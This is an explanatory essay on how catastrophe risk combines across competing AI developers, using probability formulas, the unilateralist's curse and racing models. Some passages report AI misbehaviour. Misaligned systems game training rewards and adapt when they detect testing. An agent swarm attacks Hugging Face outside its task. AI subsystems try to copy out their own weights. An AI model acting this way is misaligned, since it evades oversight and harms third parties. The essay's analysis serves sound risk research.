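# The least careful AI developer: how catastrophe risk combines across many AI labs

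## The claim that the least careful AI developer sets the risk

Several companies are building AI systems that may eventually do most of the intellectual work people do. They differ in how thoroughly they test those systems, how well they secure them and how willing they are to withhold one. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe think the least careful company sets the risk for everyone. If they are right, one company's great care does little to make the world safer, because some rival will be less careful.

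At least one developer has built its policy around this idea. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, Anthropic describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others carry on without strong ones. The company writes that the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and those that held back could no longer do useful work on safety. Anthropic has used the same sentence since February 2026, when it dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It says this scenario has not yet arisen. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim, because it uses the claim to justify not binding itself alone.

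In an academic version of the claim that appeared in October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that a "unilateralist's curse" may apply to AI development, which would leave the outcome in the hands of "the least cautious actor". The curse arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone. Whichever of them judges the risk lowest takes the step, even if all the others think it too dangerous. The paper presents this only as a possibility for AI, and its actors are often states because it is mostly about the United States and China.

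Anthropic's statement is about a developer with weak safeguards, whereas Rendall and colleagues' is about the developer most willing to go ahead. A company with strong safeguards could still be the one that goes ahead because its judgement is too optimistic.

### Catastrophe, alignment and safeguards

A frontier developer is an organisation whose AI models are among the most capable in the world. These models are general-purpose, so one system can write text, program and answer expert questions in science. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, come from the wide use of AI more than from a lapse at one company. The argument about the least careful developer concerns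 the most severe cases of malicious use and malfunction.

Catastrophe means harm on a global scale. Misuse, where a model does what a malicious person asks, is one route to it. Anthropic names two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model gives significant help to people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree who want to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. At the higher level, a well-funded team could use the model in place of a leading specialist. There are only a few hundred such specialists, and their scarcity now limits the design of new weapons, including weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

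The other route is loss of control, which requires no malicious person. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developer intends, and a misaligned system pursues other aims. Rendall and colleagues describe how misalignment can happen. Developers train models partly by reward, which only approximates what they want, so a capable system may find an unintended way to collect it. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's aims, since many different aims would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour after release. Current models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Even without being hostile, a misaligned system could harm people as a side effect, for instance by using up resources they need.

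Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review from the same year whose author found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent the harm a model could do. They include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring of what the model does, and security against theft. Some users try to get past the filters with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse.

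The risk depends heavily on who holds a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the system operates. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. The developer cannot recall them or force later users to keep the filters on. Someone who steals unpublished weights can also run and alter the model, so a careful company with poor security can end up supplying a careless company or a criminal.

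Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary.

### The field in late 2026

A handful of American companies lead AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the front, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX also train models at or near the frontier. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Its newest released model in mid-November was Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are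 generally six to twelve months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). These leads may soon matter more. Zinner quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI research doubling the pace of AI progress, a judgement based on the models it expects rather than those it has. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

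### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that the least careful developer sets the risk may mean that risks add up across developers, that the worst developer accounts for most of the total, or that the worst developer wins the competition. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each raises a different question about what good a careful developer does.

The most modest of these claims is that risks add up. Anthropic writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, not on one. If a failure at any single developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, then every developer adds to the total risk, even the careful ones, so it is fair to ask whether one more careful developer makes the world safer.

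Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist, because other companies could adopt its published safety methods and would feel pressure to match its practices. He also grants that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore lowers the overall risk only if its influence on rivals' safety reduces risk by more than its own models and the extra speed add.

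The claim that the worst developer dominates the total risk is stronger, and arithmetic alone does not establish it. In an invented example, four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, a fifth has a 10% chance, and their failures are independent. The total risk is about 13.5%, and most of it comes from the fifth developer. Halving the fifth developer's risk lowers the total by almost five percentage points, while halving the risk of one of the other four lowers it by less than half a point. But if those four each have a 5% chance instead, the total rises to about 27%, and together they contribute more of it than the fifth does. Whether the worst developer dominates therefore depends on how unequal the risks from actual companies are.

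If the claim is right, should an already careful company take further care, or would the same effort do more good at the least careful one? One piece of testimony suggests that companies differ less in care than they would have to for the claim to hold. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns against blaming this on one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This is somewhat more credible because he is admitting a fault at his own firm, but he also has a reason to describe the fault as industry-wide, since he is calling for industry-wide rules.

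Even identifying the least careful developer is hard. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Outsiders disagree about Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

The selection claim is about which developer wins the race. Rendall and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks, is faster and easier to develop if the developer ignores its safety. Developers that drop safety may therefore get there first, and the fear of losing could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners too. If only the first developer to reach some decisive level of capability matters, the low risk of the careful companies that come second and third doesn't make anyone safer.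 This is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks add up, which counts every developer, so people who say "the least careful developer sets the risk" to mean both are combining two different assumptions.

Selection makes it urgent for a careful developer to know whether caution loses the race and, if it does, whether to keep up anyway. Anthropic seems to think it must keep up. thezvi reports that, after a White House accord on AI in September, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". A company can use this reasoning to justify hurrying at any time.

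The selection claim does not fit the current ranking of AI companies very well. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is in front. Either caution slows a company less than the claim implies, or the leader is less cautious than it believes. Amodei has his own explanation, which he calls a race to the top. He writes that recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice say so to the companies they turn down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his rivals' motives, but the mechanism he describes would work against selection.

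Anthropic is now testing unilateral restraint on a small scale, slowing down while its rivals remain free to continue. It has paused releases and postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur puts the delay at six weeks or more, which is a substantial part of a lead of a few months but much shorter than the open-ended pause that the company's policy warns against.

### If a careful developer could protect everyone

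All of this assumes that a failure at the least careful company leads to a catastrophe, which it need not. Amodei expects AI systems, properly directed, to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If the first developer with a very powerful system is careful, and that system can find and stop dangerous ones that come later, the total risk falls towards the risk from that developer alone, and it hardly matters how reckless later developers are.

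Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument about countries in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that time to work on alignment at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because the plan assumes that China would not start a war to prevent American superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), that the United States could then get China to accept its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would care about safety once it had won. They add that a monopoly on such power could serve a dictator at home.

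These are good objections to a national race, but they are mainly political, and they leave open whether a careful company's AI could stop a careless company's. Analysts disagree about this, according to the paper. Some expect AI to favour attackers, for example by making new biological weapons possible. Others propose developing it in forms that favour defence, which Rendall and colleagues say needs more research. They are firmer in saying that people could stop a misaligned system only before it reached superintelligence. A protector would therefore have to be ahead of that system and act before then.

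That depends heavily on the careful developer winning, which would contradict the selection claim. Amodei does not want to rely on this, and says that his race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Weaker protection would still help. In the first set of invented figures, a defence that stopped half of all failures at other companies would cut the fifth developer's contribution from 10% to 5%, which is still five times the risk that any of the careful four started with.

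## How the risks of several developers combine

Whether the least careful developer determines the total risk depends on how failures at different developers combine. The simplest assumption is the any-failure rule, under which one developer's failure in a given period is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Let p stand for the per-developer risk, the probability that one developer's systems cause a catastrophe over the period. That developer's chance of causing none is 1 − p. If failures are independent, so that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, these chances multiply. The total risk P from n developers is then:

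P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In the earlier invented example, four careful developers have a risk of 1% each and the careless one has a risk of 10%. Suppose the careless developer's risk were 20% instead. The chance that none of the four careful developers fails is 0.99 to the fourth power, or 96.1%. Multiplying this by the careless developer's 80% chance of not failing gives 76.8%, so the total risk is 23.2%. Adding the five risks gives slightly more, 24%, because it double-counts the cases in which two developers fail.

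If the four careful developers each halve their risk from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls only to 21.6%. If the careless one halves its risk from 20% to 10%, the total falls to 13.5%. Most of this difference comes from the size of the cut, which is ten percentage points at the careless developer and two across the four careful ones combined. A cut of the same size matters only a little more at the careless developer, where one percentage point lowers the total by 0.96 of a point, compared with 0.78 at a careful developer.

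People seem to find this kind of problem hard. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity. Participants gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Someone with the same habit would spread safety effort too evenly across AI companies. But many of the threats in the experiment were very likely, and Elga agrees in an online discussion that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each threat is above 90%.

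The best way to divide the money also depends on how much each dollar lowers the risk at each company. A careful company has probably already made the cheap improvements, which is a reason to expect the same effort to lower risk more at a careless one, if it accepts the help.

### Risk that builds up over time

A company keeps adding risk for as long as it develops and runs AI systems. Economists describe such a risk by its hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year, this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding a catastrophe in each short interval.

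If H is a developer's cumulative hazard, its chance of causing no catastrophe is e^(−H). Multiplying these chances across independent developers gives the any-failure rule in another form:

P = 1 − e^−(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)

Hazards therefore add exactly, unlike probabilities. A risk of 1% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.010, and a risk of 20% to one of 0.223. The five developers' hazards sum to 0.263, which again gives a combined risk of 23.2%. The careless developer accounts for 85% of the total hazard.

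Relying on careful developers alone becomes less safe the longer the danger lasts. Without the careless company, the other four have a total risk of 3.9% over one period but 33% over ten periods of the same length. Removing the careless company would therefore cut the ten-period risk from 93% to 33%, which most people would still find far too high.

### Limits that hold however failures are related

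Failures at real companies are unlikely to be independent. Even if nobody knows how they are related, the total risk is at least the largest single risk, because a failure at that one developer would already be a catastrophe, and at most the sum of all the risks, because the sum counts every failure at least once.

largest p ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total risk for the five developers is between 20% and 24%. It is 24% if no two developers fail in the same period. It is 20% if failures overlap completely, so that a careful developer fails only when the careless one does too. This is the only case in which the worst developer alone determines the total. Halving the careful developers' risks then doesn't change the total, while halving the careless developer's risk lowers it to 10%.

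*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an economic model in which the players' risks overlap completely. Each player develops a version of the same technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. The danger threshold is the same for everyone, and nobody knows it in advance. If any player's version crosses it, everyone loses. The probability of a catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, because if a more tightly restricted version would cross the threshold, the least restricted one would too.

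Polborn's historical example is the fear, during the Second World War, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists disagreed about the odds, but whether it would happen depended on the laws of physics, which were the same for the American and German projects. If both projects had exploded bombs of equal power, the second explosion would have added no risk of ignition. The example fits AI less well, because a company can also make mistakes that others don't, such as failing to protect a model's weights from theft.

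The upper limit means that the other developers can add no more to the total than the sum of their own risks, which is four points in the example. When that sum is small compared with the worst developer's risk, the claim about the least careful developer is nearly true, and it hardly matters how failures are related. If the same 24 points were spread evenly, at 4.8% each, the total could be anything from 4.8% to 24%, depending on how failures are related.

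The worst of five developers accounts for more than half of the sum of their risks only if its risk is more than four times the average of the others. With ten developers, its risk must be more than nine times the average of the others. This condition becomes harder to meet as more companies reach the frontier, unless the newcomers are much more careful than the worst company already there.

### Common causes

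A common cause is a shared fact, method or supplier that makes several developers fail or succeed together. The difficulty of alignment may be the most important one. Developers use similar training methods, so if those methods cannot align a very capable system, they will probably fail at every company that builds one. Several companies had similar incidents in 2026, which makes it harder to treat their failures as unrelated.

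A simple model separates the shared part of the risk from the rest. Let c be the probability that alignment is too hard for the methods everyone uses, in which case every developer fails. Otherwise each developer fails independently, with its own smaller probability q:

P = c + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)]

In the version of the example where all five developers have a risk of 4.8%, the total risk is 7.9% if c is 4%, compared with 21.8% if the failures were independent. The fifth developer adds only 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.9, because in most cases where it fails, the other four fail too.

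Although the total is lower in this model, one company's extra care may do little to reduce it, even if all its rivals are just as careful. More care at one developer lowers its own q but not c. Lowering c requires better alignment methods that every developer adopts, or an agreement that nobody builds such systems until those methods exist.

It is hard to know how much of the real risk developers share. A second paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models racing between AI companies. It adds the companies' hazards together and treats a catastrophe at any of them as a loss for all. The main version of the model gives each of N companies one Nth of the industry's hazard, so an extra company developing at the same speed adds nothing to the total. Another version gives every company a fixed hazard. The baseline scenario has three companies and a 75% chance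 of catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a forecasting group's worked example. By the hazard formula, a fourth company at the same speed would leave this chance at 75% in the main version and raise it to 84% with fixed hazards. Gan says the main version does not estimate what a real extra company would add.

Whether risks add up across developers or are shared between them may depend on the type of hazard. Gan's papers distinguish the danger of using a model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The danger from use probably largely adds up across companies, because each system in use is another chance for something to go wrong. The danger of a new level of capability is more likely to be shared. If the first company reaches that level safely, that is some evidence that a second company using the same methods will too.

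Developers can also become less dangerous by learning from one another's near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how a developer could show that its AI is safe enough to use, considers many AI subsystems inside one company. It rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for their combined risk because a company that catches one system trying to copy its own weights out will watch similar systems more closely or withdraw them. The combined risk then depends on whether an attempt succeeds before the company catches that attempt or another.

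If nine in ten attempts failed and were detected, and the first detection led to a complete stop, the total risk could not exceed about 10%, however many systems there were. This effect is probably much weaker across companies, because the company that detects an attempt has to warn its rivals, and they have to act on the warning while competing with it.

### If only the winner matters

The winner-decides rule assumes that a catastrophe depends only on the first developer to reach a decisive level of capability. Polborn attributes this assumption to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which all other teams stop once one has succeeded, and only the successful team's safety counts. Here p means the probability of a catastrophe if that developer wins. If w is its chance of winning and someone always wins, the total risk is a weighted average:

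P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the five developers in the original example are equally likely to win, the total risk is 4.8%. It rises to 10.5% if the careless developer wins half the time, and reaches 20% only if that developer is certain to win. The winner-decides total is an average of the developers' risks, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The any-failure total is always at least as high as the largest risk, so for the same developers the winner-decides rule never gives a higher total. The table compares the two rules.

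| How risks combine | Total risk | Careful four halve their risks | Careless one halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, no overlap | 24% | 22% | 14% |
| Any failure, independent | 23.2% | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Any failure, complete overlap | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Winner decides, equal chances | 4.8% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Winner decides, careless one wins half the time | 10.5% | 10.25% | 5.5% |

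Making the careless developer safer lowers the total risk most in every row, but that follows from the twentyfold gap between the invented risks. The rules differ much more in how else a careful company can lower the total. If only the winner matters, the company can do so without becoming safer, by taking some of the careless developer's chance of winning. Cutting that chance from 50% to 25% lowers the total from 10.5% to 5.75%, almost as much as halving the careless developer's risk. Overtaking another careful company doesn't change the total. Under the any-failure rule, finishing ahead of the careless developer lowers the total only if the winner can then stop it.

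Whether a new careful company raises or lowers the total risk also depends on the rule. If any failure is enough and failures are independent, adding a sixth developer with a 1% risk raises the total from 23.2% to 23.9%. If only the winner matters and all developers are equally likely to win, adding it lowers the total from 4.8% to 4.2%, because it sometimes wins in place of the careless one. Anthropic's founding theory, that its existence lowers the overall risk, is therefore much easier to defend if only the winner matters.

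### Why a third developer can seem to add so little

A discussion under the blog post *marginal risk is bs* shows how much these assumptions matter. The post criticizes judging an AI system only by the risk it adds to what other companies already create. Its author argued that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is too large to excuse if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

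A commenter replied with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then. Each is equally likely to build one first. The outcome depends only on whether the first system is aligned, because an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones.

With three developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system is misaligned 90% of the time, so the risk of extinction is 89.28%. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds it is 96% and the risk of extinction is 86.4%. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, although a developer on its own would create a risk of 72%.

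The third developer adds so little because it makes a difference only when neither of the others builds the system, which happens 4% of the time. Otherwise, someone else builds one anyway, and the third developer at most replaces one dangerous winner with an equally dangerous one. This result depends mostly on the very high chance that each developer builds the system. If each had only a 1% chance, the third would add 0.88 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.9 that the first adds. The post's author accepted the criticism and noted that the original estimate is more accurate when risks are small.

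The example also assumes that the newcomer is as unsafe as the others. If the third developer had a 50% chance of aligning its system, its arrival would lower the total from 86.4% to 76.1%. Any chance above about 19% would lower it. But the calculation leaves out how a new competitor affects the others' behaviour, and according to the post, more competition may encourage more risk-taking.

Even if the arithmetic is right, 2.88 points is a poor measure of responsibility. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that its presence adds only that much, but the three figures total less than nine points, so responsibility for more than 80 points of the risk would be assigned to no one. Some companies already apply a form of this reasoning in their policies by allowing weaker safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with less protection, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk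 Relative to Competitors*.

### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described different ways individual efforts can combine into a shared good. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. If each farm on a low-lying island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine and share the results, everyone can use the best one.

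*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to that work, also gives a formula for cases between a weakest link and a simple sum. The formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Every weight is one for a simple sum, while for a weakest-link good the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others have zero.

Under the any-failure rule, the common description of AI safety as a weakest-link problem is exact only if failures overlap completely. If failures are independent, one point of extra safety at the careless developer lowers the combined risk by 0.96 points, and one point at a careful developer lowers it by 0.78. This is much closer to a simple sum, in which every point would count fully, than to a weakest link, in which only the careless developer's safety would count. Improvements at careful companies therefore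 still matter, although the careless developer has more risk to remove.

If only the winner matters, safety is a weakest-link good when the least careful developer is sure to win and a best-shot good when the most careful one is. Otherwise it falls between the two, depending on each developer's chance of winning. Safety is also a best-shot good if one careful developer's AI can protect everyone from the others' failures. So is published alignment research, because one company's solution can lower the shared risk c for every company that uses it. In the case of complete overlap, a developer could therefore be wasting effort on its own safeguards but still do a great deal of good by publishing its methods.

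The type of good also affects how hard each company tries. With a best-shot good, each has a reason to leave the work to someone else. With a weakest-link good, each has less opportunity to do this, because nobody else can make up for a shortfall. In Hirshleifer's two-person case, each person matches the other's contribution up to the level the less willing one would choose, and the more willing one gains nothing by contributing more. Polborn is less hopeful about dangerous technologies, because a developer that restrains itself also gives up some of its chance of winning.

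## Why the least cautious developer may act first and win

A developer that holds back cannot make its rivals do the same. One of them may take a dangerous step first because it underestimates the danger (selection by optimism) or because it has skipped safety work that slows the others down (selection by speed). Selection by optimism can occur even if safety work takes no time and every company wants what is best for the world, while selection by speed can occur even if all the companies agree about the danger. Rendall and colleagues use both arguments against an AI race, but the two effects have different remedies.

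### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can take an action alone, the action may be taken too often even if every member wants what is best for all. Each member has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and these estimates contain errors. Since one willing member is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even if the average is accurate. In the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions, the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

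One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them in, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematical version gives the action a true value V, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, the action is harmful, and an actor mistakes it for a good one only if its error is greater than 1. The probability of this is 15.9%. The any-failure formula gives the chance that at least one of N actors makes the mistake:

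P = 1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

A single actor therefore goes ahead with a probability of 16%. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the example is selfish or biased. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 above the truth, which is enough to make an action worth −1 look slightly beneficial.

The curse weakens quickly as the action gets worse relative to the actors' errors. If V is −2, the chance that one of five actors goes ahead falls to 11%, and if V is −3 it is below 1%. An AI catastrophe would be extremely bad, but researchers disagree so much about the danger of advanced AI that the errors may be very large too, so the curse may still be strong.

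The number of actors also matters less if they make the same mistakes. If all five shared a single error, the chance of a harmful action would stay at 16%. AI companies use similar methods and see much of the same evidence, so adding another company probably raises the risk by less than the formula suggests.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should be less willing to act alone. The most obvious way to achieve this is to share data and reasoning before anyone decides. But sometimes the information is dangerous to share, and experts often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

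Actors who cannot consult one another can each raise their threshold for going ahead, as a sensible bidder lowers a bid to allow for the winner's curse. The paper calculates the best threshold when the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four actors, this cuts the chance that any of them takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. However, 6% of the time nobody takes an action worth +1, which somebody would almost certainly have taken without the higher threshold.

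A group can also take the decision away from its individual members, who remain free to disagree with the result. "The Unilateralist's Curse" summarizes this as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote among five actors cuts the chance of taking an action worth −1 from 58% to 3%. Even leaving the decision to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest, would cut it to 16%. American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

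Voting works less well if the voters' opinions have a common source. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, so a majority reflects only one person's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that people who think an action is harmful may never acquire the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can take it leaves them out. This problem seems especially relevant to AI, because a vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to build.

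### Rational actors are less cursed

The 58% figure depends on the assumption that actors follow their own estimates without considering when their decision would make a difference. An actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably seen evidence against going ahead.

Suppose that an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five actors has private evidence that points the right way three times out of four. An actor with favourable evidence would normally put the chance that the action is good at 75%. But if the other four all have unfavourable evidence, the chance is 1 in 28, so an actor who considers this possibility will hesitate.

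A rational actor should still go ahead sometimes. If all five always held back, their inaction would reveal nothing about their evidence, and each would again have reason to trust its own. When wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, the stable outcome is that each actor with favourable evidence goes ahead a little less than half the time. The group then takes a bad action 43% of the time, compared with 76% if all five follow their evidence. With ten actors, the figures are 43% and 94%. Mistakes are still common with rational actors, but adding more actors no longer makes one almost certain. A majority vote among the five would lower the error rate to 10%.

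Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors could manage the unilateralist's curse without communicating, but they doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning in practice. Experiments support this doubt. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) found that people usually act alone too often, based on eight experiments with 1,518 participants, some of them AI researchers or elected policymakers. Participants were more restrained when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high, because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. Frontier AI fits these conditions fairly well, although at a large company no one person may feel solely responsible.

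Institutions can also make up for individual errors. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, which tends to happen when a technology is new, regulation is weak and the worst outcome is rare but extreme. He gives future AI as an example that meets all of these conditions.

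### AI developers do not share one aim

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists the conditions for the curse, including shared goals, fallible judgement and the power to act alone. AI developers are fallible and can mostly train and release models without asking their rivals. But they also want revenue, investment and the advantages of being first, so it is hard to treat them as altruists who differ only in their estimates.

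*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2022)* separates what decision-makers believe about a system's alignment from the drawbacks and benefits they consider. A company could release a dangerous system because it wrongly believes the system is aligned, or because it expects to gain enough to accept the risk. If each actor in the example with a true value of −1 also expects a private gain of 0.5, the chance that a single actor goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%. Sharing evidence would reduce the actors' errors but not their private gain.

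The curse also assumes that the value of an action doesn't depend on who takes it. AI companies often think it does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding whether to deploy AGI. If both are equally likely to align it, the cost of a catastrophe drops out of the choice between leading and following, because the follower suffers just as much from the leader's failure. If one player thinks it is more likely to succeed than its rival, following looks more dangerous, and leading has an extra value:

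extra value = D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance of alignment)

Here D is the loss from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth 1, the loss is 10, and a player puts its own chance of alignment at 90% and its rival's at 80%, this extra value is 1, more than the 0.9 the player can expect from the prize itself. The more such a player fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan calls the extra value a "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

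Two rivals cannot both be right in thinking they are the safer one. If one is right, and the risk depends only on the winner's safety, that developer could lower the risk by hurrying, provided it doesn't give up too much safety to get ahead. Tan treats this behaviour as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two are better kept separate, because in the original curse actors misjudge an action that has the same value for all of them, and no one gains by acting first.

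### When less safety means more speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the winner-decides rule applies.

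Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6, while a careless team has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the careful team scores 0.3 and the careless team scores 0.4. The careless team wins despite being less capable, and the chance of a disaster is 90%.

If both teams' capabilities double and their safety levels stay the same, the careful team now wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and the chance of a disaster is 40%. Whether the careless team wins therefore depends on μ, which represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If building it is much harder, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

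The model also assumes that every unit of safety costs a unit of speed, which real safety work may not do. And it gives victory to the highest score with certainty, although research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this assumption with a probability of winning:

chance that team 1 wins = e^(m × score₁) / (e^(m × score₁) + e^(m × score₂))

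The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With the original scores of 0.3 and 0.4, the careful team wins 48% of the time if m is 1, and the chance of a disaster is 66%. If m is 10, the careful team wins 27% of the time, and the chance of a disaster is 77%. That chance approaches the original 90% as m rises further. A careful team that is slightly behind is therefore more likely to win when luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are also usually more dangerous when the competitors choose their own levels of safety.

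### What happens when the careful team responds

So far the careful team has kept its safety at 0.6 even though this makes it lose. It could instead cut its safety to just under 0.5, win the race and lower the chance of disaster from 90% to a little over 50%. Anthropic's remark that safety is impossible from second place follows roughly this logic. But the careless team can cut its own safety in response.

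Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The result depends on enmity, e, which measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

If everyone's capability is public, let Δ be the gap between the two most capable teams. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to accept a level of safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. A successful AI of its own is worth 1 to the runner-up, and a successful AI built by the leader is worth 1 − e. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when:

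leader's safety − Δ = (1 − e) × leader's safety

This gives the leader a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. In the example Δ is 0.4, so with full enmity the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of a disaster is 60%. Either halving the enmity or doubling both capabilities lowers that chance to 20%.

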